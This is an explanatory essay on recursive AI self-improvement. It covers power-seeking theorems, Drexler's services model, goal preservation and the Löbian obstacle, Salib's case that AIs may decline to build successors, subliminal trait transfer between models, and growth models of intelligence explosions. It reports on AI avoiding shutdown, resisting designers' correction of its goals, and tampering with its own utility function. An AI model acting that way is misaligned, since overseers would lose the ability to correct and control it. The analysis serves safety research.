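Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, called the early arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version. They modeled environments as Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of where each action leads. A reward function assigns a number to each state. They defined the power of a state, roughly, as how well a perfect agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions.

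A small example shows why avoiding shutdown tends to be the best policy. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in one of four states. One is being shut down, and it can reach the other three only by avoiding shutdown. The agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so only the final state matters. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the best policy is to avoid it.

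Turner and colleagues proved that at least half of the arrangements favour avoiding shutdown in an environment like this. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised this lower bound to three quarters. With a million final states instead of four, shutdown might be best in only one arrangement in a million.

The theorem has several conditions:

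- The agent behaves optimally in a finite environment that it can fully observe. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and most real tasks hide some of the relevant facts.
- The environment has the right symmetry. The larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one.
- The main result is for agents that maximise average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. Another result holds for every γ but needs stricter symmetry. At γ = 0 the agent looks only at the next reward, and if the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, it is no more likely to choose the branch with more options.
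- "Most" means most ways of rearranging the rewards, each counted equally. Engineers do not choose goals at random.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses the last condition, since a tendency across possible goals need not hold for a particular agent. Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the first condition by extending the result to many non-optimal decision-makers, as long as someone can redirect them from one goal to another. The theorem makes Bostrom's argument more precise for agents that look far ahead, but both assume the long horizon.

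### Why a capable planner would delegate

A subsystem is anything that a system builds or runs to serve its purposes. Building one, like self-improvement, takes work now for a later benefit. If a tool takes 50 steps to build and saves 5 steps per use, it has to be used ten times before it has saved as many steps as it took to build. An agent has a reason to build the tool if it has a year of similar work ahead, but not if it is about to finish its only task.

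A capable planner could use ordinary programs, copies of itself and specialised agents as subsystems. An ordinary program can add numbers without the errors that Sinha and colleagues found in language models. Copies let the planner work on many things at once, and Bostrom notes that software agents can easily duplicate themselves exactly. Specialised agents can be smaller and cheaper, and they can be more reliable because they start without the earlier history. Sinha and colleagues found that removing this history made mistakes less likely to cause more mistakes.

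Delegation also has drawbacks. The planner has to describe each job, check the result and fit the pieces together. If a project needs 100 subtasks and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, all of them succeed only 37% of the time, so splitting up a task helps little unless the parts are checked. Copies cannot speed up steps that have to wait for each other, and they may all make the same mistakes. If every agent has to communicate with every other, 10 agents need 45 links and 100 agents need 4,950. A hierarchy needs fewer links but passes instructions through more intermediaries. The planner also has to consider whether its subsystems will keep pursuing its goals.

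Subsystems can also extend a system's reach beyond its planning horizon. A coding agent might finish its job within an hour and give no weight to anything after that, but a nightly automatic test it set up could keep running for years. Long-lasting effects are therefore weak evidence that a system has long-term aims.

### Improvement without a long-term planner

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks AI could improve itself recursively without any system that has long-term aims. He calls this alternative Comprehensive AI Services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described a service as something a system does for someone using bounded time and resources. Examples include translating a book, designing a chip, and training a model to translate books.

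In this picture, one system proposes new algorithms, another tests them, and others use the results to build products. Together they speed up AI research, including research on these systems themselves. This meets the definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI), but no single system rewrites itself, and people can set the tasks and judge the results. Drexler argues that anyone able to build a self-improving agent could more easily use the same technology to speed up ordinary development. Companies would also have good reason to do so, because separate components are easier to test and replace.

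Drexler accepts the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and uses it to argue against the fear that AI will seek power. A very intelligent system could therefore have a goal that ends when its task ends. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and a more intelligent version would not need one. Drexler argues that pursuing long-term subgoals would waste such a system's resources, and that developers who optimise it for speed and cost would tend to remove those subgoals.

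Services as a whole might still accumulate resources and improve their technology. Drexler calls these tendencies "tropisms", after the way plants grow towards light. The world economy already behaves like this, although nobody plans all of it. Companies acquire resources and refine their technology through a huge number of limited tasks.

The Towers of Hanoi system supports part of this account. It completed a plan of more than a million steps, although each call to a model handled only one move. People had written the long plan into the program around the models. A project whose steps nobody knows in advance is harder to divide this way, because some part of the system has to keep deciding what to do next. If that part is an AI with a lasting objective, the collection of services contains a long-term planner.

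*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that the 2019 report neglected foundation models, large models that can do many different tasks, and gave the impression that developers would train a separate system from scratch for each job. Drexler's update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, extends the account to language models and treats general intelligence as a property of a flexible system of services. One general model can perform many separate, limited tasks, but it also makes a long-term agent much easier to build, since a developer only has to give the model a lasting goal, a memory and permission to continue.

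Drexler concedes much of this. His 2019 report finds "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects that people will probably build general agents unless someone actively prevents it. The report mainly argues that capable services could come first and help people control those agents. It therefore gives better reasons to doubt that a long-term planner is inevitable than to dismiss the risk of one.

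### What training and customers reward

Training on short tasks gives a model no direct reason to develop long-term aims. If each exercise ends when a bug is fixed, caring about next year earns no extra reward. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, adds that people's intuitions about intelligence come from minds that evolved, and may mislead them about AI. These are good reasons not to assume that a model's aims will extend further ahead as its ability grows. Long-term aims are still possible, because training rewards behaviour, and a model with such aims could fix the bug just as well.

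There is more reason to expect long-term aims if developers train systems on long projects. Sinha and colleagues point out that people are often paid for their time, so an agent that can complete longer tasks may be worth more. An agent that has to deliver something after a month must choose its actions from the first day with that result in mind. Soares argues in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that this ability goes together with wanting, in the sense that the system keeps steering towards a target when obstacles push it off course. One commenter objected that a person can think up a plan for destroying the world without wanting to carry it out. A person can write such a plan without wanting the outcome, but carrying out a month-long project requires steady pursuit of some result.

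A month-long project requires an agent to plan only a month ahead. Until it delivered the project, the agent would have reasons to stay switched on, secure computing power and build tools, but it would not have those reasons afterward. Commercial demand is therefore good evidence that AI systems will plan weeks or months ahead, but much weaker evidence that they will have aims reaching decades ahead.

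Some customers, however, will want work with no end, such as running an investment fund or keeping a company profitable. Drexler warns of "enormous risks" if autonomous corporations used advanced AI to maximise profit without constraint, but expects senior decision-makers to keep control of strategy. A system that can make excellent decisions can also give people excellent options. Speed matters in missile defence or financial trading, but long-term strategy usually leaves time for people to choose.

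This is plausible for a government choosing its nuclear strategy. It is less convincing for a small firm that uses an agent to avoid paying a manager, or for a director who cannot tell which of the AI's options is best. Such customers might give an agent a goal with no end date because supervising it costs money.

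## Would successors and subsystems keep the original goals?

Suppose an owner tells an agent to keep a company profitable indefinitely. The agent probably won't keep its original form for long, because developers will release better models and the agent may rewrite parts of itself. Its plan can outlast the original version only if later versions, and the subsystems it leaves running, still pursue the same goal.

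### Why an agent might protect its goals

An agent that aims at profit has a reason to keep that aim. If it rewrote itself to care about chess instead, its later self would neglect profit, so the change would be bad by its present standards. Omohundro and Bostrom both list goal preservation among the tendencies that serve almost any final goal.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that whether a self-modifying agent keeps its original goals depends on how it judges the future. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent chooses the actions with the highest expected total. In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Because of a bug in the interface, a certain command replaces the agent's utility function with one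 that always returns 1.

Say the agent expects to average 0.5 per step and has a discount factor of 0.99, which makes playing on worth 50. There are three ways it might assess the command:

- It judges the future by the utility function it will have then. After the command every step scores 1, for a total of 100, the highest possible. The agent uses the bug and has no further reason to play well.
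- It judges the future by its current utility function and foresees how the command would change its behaviour. Its later self would stop trying to win, so the command is worth less than 50 and the agent leaves it alone.
- It uses its current utility function but overlooks the effect on its own behaviour. The command then makes no difference to its calculations, and it might change itself by accident.

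Only an agent that foresees changes to its utility function and judges them by its current one reliably keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can produce agents that change their utility functions. Their theorem also does not rule out other kinds of cheating, since an agent that would never alter its utility function might still tamper with the program that reports who won.

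Goal preservation can be bad for the designers. If they gave the agent the wrong goal, it has the same reason to resist their correction as any other change. An agent meant to learn its goal gradually from people might even rewrite itself to stop learning.

### Rewriting only after a proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. It makes a change only once it has proved that the change will increase its expected utility.

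*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves that no general procedure can decide whether a rewrite is an improvement. For example, a rewrite might first run some unfamiliar program to the end and then do the agent's job twice as fast. This rewrite is useless if the unfamiliar program never ends, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will end.

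A Gödel machine could still prove that some particular rewrites are good, such as replacing a sorting routine with a faster one that gives the same results. It is much harder to prove anything about more important changes. To prove that new training data would make a model better at running a company, the machine would need axioms that describe customers, competitors and the effect of billions of weights. Nobody has such axioms, so programs inspired by the Gödel machine test their rewrites on benchmarks instead.

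Testing a successor can require many trials. Turchin reports a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1% improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games. A score of 5,050 to 4,950 would be weak evidence of improvement, since an equally good program would do at least that well about one time in six, ignoring draws. A change in goals could be harder to detect than a change in playing strength, because it might affect behaviour only in situations that the tests leave out.

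### Löb's theorem and the successor problem

Proofs have a deeper problem when the successor also relies on proofs. A system usually builds a more capable successor to find solutions it could not find itself. It therefore can't check all of the successor's actions in advance and has to trust the successor's reasoning. MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls this kind of reasoning about one's future versions "Vingean reflection".

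Let T be a proof system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference that includes ordinary arithmetic. Suppose an agent acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It might argue:

1. The successor will take an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. So T proves the safety of every action the successor takes.
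3. Whatever T proves is true.
4. So every action the successor takes is safe.

Line 3 looks harmless, since the agent already relies on T for everything it does. But the agent's own rule requires it to prove line 3 inside T, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way. For any statement P:

*If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.*

T can therefore prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it already proves P. Before the agent could trust a successor's proof that "action 17 is safe", it would have to prove this itself, which is the work it wanted the successor to do. If T could prove such a conditional for every statement, it would also prove false statements such as 0 = 1.

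Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", and "P is false" is added to T as an extra axiom. The enlarged system can deduce that T does not prove P. Adding "P is false" leads to a contradiction only if T proves P, so the enlarged system has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result it must be inconsistent, so T proves P.

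Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, called this problem the Löbian obstacle. They wanted "tiling" agents, which would approve successors built on the same pattern. Löb's theorem prevents an agent that reasons in a proof system T from trusting all of T's proofs, so the agent cannot certify even its own future reasoning. It also cannot trust all the proofs of a successor with a stronger system, because those include all of T's.

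### Partial ways round the obstacle

An agent can trust a successor whose proof system is weaker than its own. Let T₁ be T with the extra axiom "whatever T proves is true". An agent that reasons in T₁ has line 3 as an axiom, so it can approve a successor that reasons in T. That successor cannot approve another one like itself. Repeating this step 100 times gives a system that allows 100 generations, each able to prove less than its parent, and the last cannot approve a successor. The later generations could still be faster and know more about the world, but the method cannot support endless improvement.

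An agent could also rely on probability, and be 99.9% confident in its successor's judgement without having proved it correct. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not block such reasoning, and they sketch theorems about when an agent would not want to change itself.

Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it. If rewards depend only on behaviour, both plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent has chosen all its responses in advance, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict.

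A more realistic agent makes each decision when it arises, and can then fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that its other self chooses green, it expects to earn more by pressing red, even though pressing green twice pays the most. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues can rule this out by assuming that the agent never fails to coordinate in this way, but they call that "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

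Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It works like a betting market in which the prices are the probabilities, and no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A logical inductor comes to trust its future beliefs, so if it learned that it would later give a statement a high probability, it would do so now. Trusting its future decisions is harder, and one post listed in LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* is titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

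### What the obstacle means for neural networks

The Löbian obstacle limits the guarantees a system could have about an endless series of successors, but those guarantees were already out of reach for trained networks. It does not stop anyone from building successors to today's models. A neural network acts without a proof, and companies release models on the strength of tests. People also hand work to each other without proving that the other person reasons correctly.

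Without proof that each change preserves the original goal, small risks to that goal can add up over many changes. Testing would have to be extremely reliable to support a long series of changes, unless later versions could notice and repair the damage. They might not repair it, because a successor with a different goal has a reason to protect its own goal instead.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied how far an imperfect agent could drift. Everitt and colleagues had assumed that the agent always makes the best choice. Tětek and colleagues instead let each choice fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε. If the agent can earn between 0 and 1 per step and has discount factor γ, its largest possible loss *t* steps later is, up to a constant factor,

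min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹ , 1/(1 − γ) )

The second term is everything the agent could still earn. The first term grows exponentially because the agent discounts later losses. The agent may accept a change that loses almost no value as calculated today but ruins its performance in the distant future. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the formula reaches total loss after about 920 steps. At γ = 0.9 it does so after about 67, so an agent with a shorter planning horizon can lose its original goal sooner.

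This is a worst case, in which the agent can change anything about itself at any time and no people correct it. Real systems might drift much more slowly. Tětek and colleagues also found that mistaken beliefs are less dangerous than poor choices. An agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs about the world loses some value, but the loss doesn't grow with each round of self-modification.

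### Would an AI refuse to build a successor?

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI might decide not to build a successor if it cannot make sure that the successor shares its goals. A more capable successor with different goals would threaten its maker for the same reasons people worry about AI. It could take the resources its maker needs, or disable its maker to avoid interference.

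Salib thinks that copying the goal to a successor would often fail. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paperclips, and it learns to value bending metal because bending is how it earned its rewards. It then trains a successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is faster, and learns to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but the first AI would consider it a failure that wastes metal.

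Salib supports this with an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests, using one key for each. Training always included more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the available keys before opening the last chest, because it had learned to treat keys as valuable in themselves.

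An exact copy of an AI would have the same learned goals, but it may not serve the original's goals if they refer to the AI that holds them. For example, if an AI wants to maximise the amount of metal that it bends itself, its copy would want to maximise its own bending, and the two would compete. To give its goals to a successor that isn't a copy, an AI would first have to find them among billions of weights, which people cannot yet do reliably.

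Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib expects recognising the danger to come first and alignment last. He therefore predicts that, at least if the choice were up to the AIs, progress would pause at roughly human level until someone solved alignment. If alignment came early, AIs could improve themselves without this worry, but people would probably find it easier to align AI too.

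There are several good replies to Salib's argument. An AI may have no stake in the outcome. A coding agent whose goal ends with the current task, for example, loses nothing if next year's model has different goals. Current models can also explain the danger Salib describes and still help their developers build the next model. This shows that understanding the danger is not enough to make a system refuse to help, though it doesn't refute a prediction about more capable systems with lasting goals.

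Competition could also make an AI more willing to build a successor it doesn't fully trust. Suppose an AI would achieve 10% of what it wants on its own, 90% with a faithful successor and nothing with an unfaithful one. Building a successor is worthwhile if the chance that it is faithful exceeds one in nine. If the AI expects people or rivals to replace it soon anyway, even a small chance may be worth taking. Salib answers that AIs might agree to hold back from building successors, since they could inspect each other's code or predict the behaviour of exact copies. But inspecting the code would help only if it showed their intentions, and a neural network's code mostly doesn't.

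A cautious AI could also improve in small steps, such as getting faster chips, writing better tools, training narrow models for particular jobs, or making copies that shut down when they finish a task. Salib objects that even a large increase in speed might change an AI's priorities, and that building chips would attract human attention. These objections justify care, but they are much weaker than the case against training a new mind from scratch. For example, the coding agent that adds a testing tool to its scaffold runs little risk of creating a rival.

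*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view to Salib. It argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, and suggests that an AI might learn to build a successor that is easier to understand. Salib's argument seems strongest for an AI that has lasting goals, faces no deadline and can improve only by retraining. His argument gives little reason to expect that self-improvement will stop in general, especially while people decide which models to train.

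### Traits that pass between models

Companies often train one model on another's outputs to pass on its skills. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that this training can also pass on other traits, even when the outputs seem unrelated to them. They called the effect subliminal learning.

In one version of their experiment, the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output in the wrong format and trained a "student", which started as the same model without those instructions, on the remaining numbers. The student, GPT-4.1 nano, named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

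The researchers found a similar effect with a more worrying trait. They trained a teacher to write insecure code, and it became harmful in other ways too. Its students became more likely to give harmful answers after training on number sequences it produced, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The likely explanation is that the teacher and student start from nearly the same weights. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers pulls its weights towards the teacher's, which also affects its answers about animals. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single, very small training step. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

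It is less clear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that researchers have reproduced it with small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, but that a student only sometimes picks up the trait. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. If so, a student may be much less affected when its developers retrain all its weights. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, so the explanation is less certain for the GPT models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably.

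The experiments mean that developers may not be able to keep out an unwanted trait just by checking the content of the training data. A company could remove every harmful sentence that an old model wrote and still pass on some of the model's tendencies to its successor. Several subsystems trained from one model could acquire the same flaw, which would make them worse at catching each other's mistakes.

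However, subliminal learning is a poor way to preserve a goal on purpose. It made a preference more common without copying it faithfully, and it mostly failed between different base models, where an AI would most need help passing on its goals. A favourite animal is also much simpler than an aim that has to guide decisions for years. A developer or an AI that wanted a successor to keep such an aim would still have to find out which goals the successor had learned.

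## What decides whether improvement accelerates or fades?

If AIs do AI research, progress accelerates only if the research effort they supply grows faster than ideas get harder to find. An equation from economics makes this condition precise, and much of the recent mathematical work on recursive self-improvement (RSI) starts from it.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain technological progress in general. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

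d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

where ^ means "to the power of". The symbols have these meanings:

- *A* is the level of technology. For AI, it usually stands for efficiency, meaning how much a system can do with a given amount of computing power.
- d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which *A* is rising.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- *δ* (delta) is the productivity of each researcher, a constant that sets the overall pace.
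- *λ* (lambda) is the benefit of adding more researchers at the same time. At *λ* = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. The value is usually lower because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. At *λ* = 0.6, twice as many make about 1.5 times as much progress.
- *β* (beta) is how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which makes *β* easier to interpret:

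growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *L*^λ / *A*^β

At *β* = 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve by 29%. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows for any *β* above zero. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to growth in the number of researchers.

### Putting AI in place of the researchers

If AIs do all the research, the amount of labour depends on how much computing power the company gives them (*C*) and how efficiently they use it:

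*L* = *C* × *A*

Doubling *A* then lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting *C* × *A* into Jones's equation in place of *L* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

*C* stays fixed, so any acceleration has to come from better algorithms. The growth rate rises with *A* if *λ* is greater than *β*, and falls if *λ* is smaller.

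For example, take *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5. When efficiency doubles, twice as many AI researchers do 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as much useful work, but ideas become 2^0.5, or 1.41, times harder to find. The extra work outweighs the added difficulty, so the growth rate rises by 7% and the next doubling takes 7% less time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

The table shows what happens at different values of *β* if *λ* is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months.

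| *β* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | First ten doublings take | Model goes to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 11% longer | 15 months | 8.3 years | never |
| 0.6 | the same | 6 months | 5 years | never |
| 0.5 | 7% shorter | 3.2 months | 3.7 years | after about 7.5 years |
| 0.3 | 19% shorter | 4 weeks | 2.3 years | after about 2.7 years |

In every row, ideas get harder to find and AIs do all the research. Progress therefore doesn't necessarily slow down when ideas get harder to find, and full automation doesn't guarantee that it accelerates. Good's argument that a machine able to design machines would set off an intelligence explosion holds only in the bottom two rows.

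Progress in the top row slows but never stops. The first 20 doublings take about 32 years, compared with 10 at a steady pace. The equation cannot produce a ceiling, because in it ideas get harder to find by the same proportion at every doubling and never run out.

In the bottom two rows, the doubling times add up to a finite total, so efficiency would become infinite in a finite time (a finite-time singularity). Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects this to happen. The claim is only that the curve might fit well for a while, as an exponential curve fits the early spread of a disease that eventually runs out of people to infect.

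The results are very sensitive to *β* near the threshold. The model goes to infinity after nearly 15 years with *β* at 0.55, but never does with *β* at 0.65. Measurements of research productivity are much too rough to tell these values apart, so if the true value is near the threshold, the equation cannot predict what will happen.

### Past growth as a test, and two meanings of *r*

The threshold can also be written as a ratio, since *λ* is greater than *β* when *λ*/*β* is greater than 1. This ratio is useful because past growth rates give an estimate of it. Technology grows at a steady rate only if *L*^λ rises exactly as fast as *A*^β, which requires

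*λ*/*β* = (growth rate of *A*) / (growth rate of *L*)

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional way to judge whether the feedback loop would explode, which is to divide the number of times efficiency doubled by the number of times research inputs doubled. If efficiency doubled three times while inputs doubled twice, the ratio is 1.5 and progress would accelerate after full automation. With those numbers swapped, the ratio is 2/3 and progress would fade.

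The test assumes that a large increase in AI labour would have the same *λ* as past growth in research teams. This could be too optimistic, because faster algorithms would mainly add a huge number of parallel workers, and some research steps have to wait for others.

Papers use the letter *r* for both versions of the threshold. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β*, while others use it for the ratio *λ*/*β*. The two are easy to confuse because both equal 1 at the threshold, but they differ elsewhere. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.3, the exponent is 1.3 and the ratio is 2. A reader who mistook that 1.3 for the ratio would expect each doubling to take 9% less time than the last, rather than 19% less.

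### Several feedback loops at once

Jones's equation covers only one kind of improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general method that works with any number of feedback loops. It uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input.

Their basic model has two loops. In one, better algorithms directly affect how easy it is to find the next improvement. In the other, which they call the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. The method has three steps:

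1. Multiply the elasticities along each loop.
2. Add the results for all the loops.
3. Compare the total with 1.

Suppose a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up the discovery of improvements by 0.8%. The core loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the direct loop has a strength of 0.5, the total is 0.9. A 1% rise in efficiency therefore speeds up discovery by 0.9%, which is too little to keep the growth rate constant, so progress fades.

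If AI later becomes more useful for research, so that a 1% rise in capability speeds up discovery by 1.2%, the strength of the core loop rises to 0.6 and the total to 1.1. Progress then accelerates without any increase in outside inputs, although neither loop would have been enough alone.

Jones's equation gives the same answer as before. The direct loop has a strength of 1 − *β* and the loop through AI labour has a strength of *λ*, so their total is greater than 1 exactly when *λ* is greater than *β*. But Cunningham and colleagues only need to measure how strongly each quantity responds to the others at a given time, so they don't have to know the full equation or assume that these strengths stay constant.

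A total above 1 now may therefore not last. Cunningham and colleagues think temporary "growth spurts" are likely, because AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others. They call progress a "self-sustaining acceleration" if it speeds up without growth in outside inputs, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They roughly estimate that the total is currently below 1 but rising.

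### When AI also pays for more chips

The loops described so far run entirely through software. Cunningham and colleagues add economic loops, in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more computing power and data. A company can use the extra computing power to train larger models, run more experiments or run more AI researchers. These loops could operate across a whole economy or within one company that reinvests its revenue.

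Computing power then stops being an outside input, because AI helps to pay for it. In one of the economic loops, AI earns money, the money buys chips, and the chips train a more capable AI, which earns more money. This loop doesn't need better algorithms, and if it were strong enough, progress could accelerate even if *λ* were smaller than *β*.

When several quantities grow at once, simple addition no longer always works, because each loop can feed the others. The condition for acceleration is still that increasing all the inputs raises the speed at which they grow by a larger proportion, once the effects of every loop are included.

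*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines how these loops combine across several areas of research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other research led to a singularity within six years. Because the model includes physical technology and investment, this result applies more to the combined loops than to an AI rewriting its own software.

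*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, estimates the chance that each of three loops could sustain acceleration alone: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These figures are rough judgements, but their order makes sense because a second chip factory can copy the first, while a second software improvement needs a new idea. Chip production may also be the slowest loop, since factories take years to build.

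### Growth that beats every exponential but never becomes infinite

In the equation with a fixed exponent, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. A counterexample is

d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log *A*

In this case the growth rate is log *A*, which keeps rising, so *A* eventually overtakes every exponential. But it rises so slowly that *A* never becomes infinite. If *A* starts at 2 and time runs in suitable units, say years, then *A* is squared every year:

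2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 …

After ten years *A* has more than 300 digits, but it is still finite, as it is on every later date.

Ord suggests one way this could happen. Suppose each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the number of researchers, *A*, grows, because they can use each other's results. If each researcher's output is proportional to log *A*, the group's output is proportional to *A* × log *A*. Ord concedes that this is a narrow possibility in equations where improvements feed back instantly, since even a small tendency for ideas to get harder to find would rule it out.

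Improvement can keep accelerating forever without producing a singularity. For example, an AI company's efficiency could rise by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, with the growth rate continuing to gain ten percentage points every month. Someone who applied the standard equation to the first three months might wrongly conclude that a singularity was coming.

### Why a singularity needs ever-shorter generations

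A more important problem is that, in these equations, every improvement immediately helps with the next. They leave out the generation time, the time needed to complete one loop.

The table compares two series of generations. In one, every generation takes six months. In the other, the generations take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on.

| Generation | Finished after, at a fixed six months | Finished after, if the time halves |
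|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 18 months | 10.5 months |
| 4 | 24 months | 11.25 months |
| 10 | 5 years | 11.99 months |
| 100 | 50 years | just under 12 months |

If every generation takes the same time, only finitely many can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so *A* is always finite, even if every generation is a million times better than the last. If generation times keep halving, infinitely many generations fit into 12 months, and *A* can go to infinity even if each adds only the same small amount. Yudkowsky's 1996 argument about AIs speeding up their own computers has this form, and Ord traces it back to a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff.

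Ord proves that when improvement comes in steps, a singularity requires both that the generation times add up to a finite total and that the gains add up to more than any finite amount.

For a singularity, generation times also have to shrink quickly enough. If they were 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by the generation number), they would approach zero, but their total would grow without limit, so there would be no singularity, however large the gains.

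Shrinking doubling times can wrongly suggest that a singularity is approaching. Suppose each generation takes six months, and the first doubles efficiency, the second multiplies it by 4 and the third by 16. The average doubling time falls from six months to three and then to 1.5, but no singularity can happen because the generations are not getting shorter.

This result makes the singularity dates in the earlier table less believable. With *β* at 0.3, the twentieth doubling would have to take about three and a half days, and later ones even less. That is hard to imagine if each doubling requires training a large model. Agents can change their scaffolds within seconds, but Ord doubts that a fixed model could improve very much by redesigning its own scaffold. Other parts of the loop take months, and a new way of manufacturing chips takes decades.

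Ord therefore expects generation times to reach some minimum. If each generation multiplies efficiency by the same factor, growth would then have four phases:

1. Efficiency grows exponentially at the pace of human research.
2. AI shortens the generations, and growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. Generations cannot get any shorter, and growth is exponential again but much faster than before.
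4. Efficiency approaches a limit and levels off.

The third phase could still be extremely fast. If each generation doubled efficiency and took at least 1.5 months, efficiency could rise as much as 256-fold in a year. Ord also points out that research could become dangerously fast without continuing to accelerate. A constant tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress every year. So even if a singularity is ruled out, people may not have time to respond.

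### A reproduction number for improvements

Ord's results show how generation time limits acceleration. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines a similar delay with a threshold like the one in Jones's equation. Like the *k* of Fermi's reactor, Burtsev's reproduction number shows whether an effect grows or dies out from one round to the next. It is

*R* = *χ* × *a* / *σ*

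- *a* is how much a small rise in AI's research ability could increase the productivity of later research.
- *χ* (chi) is the share of that increase that survives testing, training and release, and reaches the next system.
- *σ* (sigma) is how much harder research becomes as a result of the same rise in ability.

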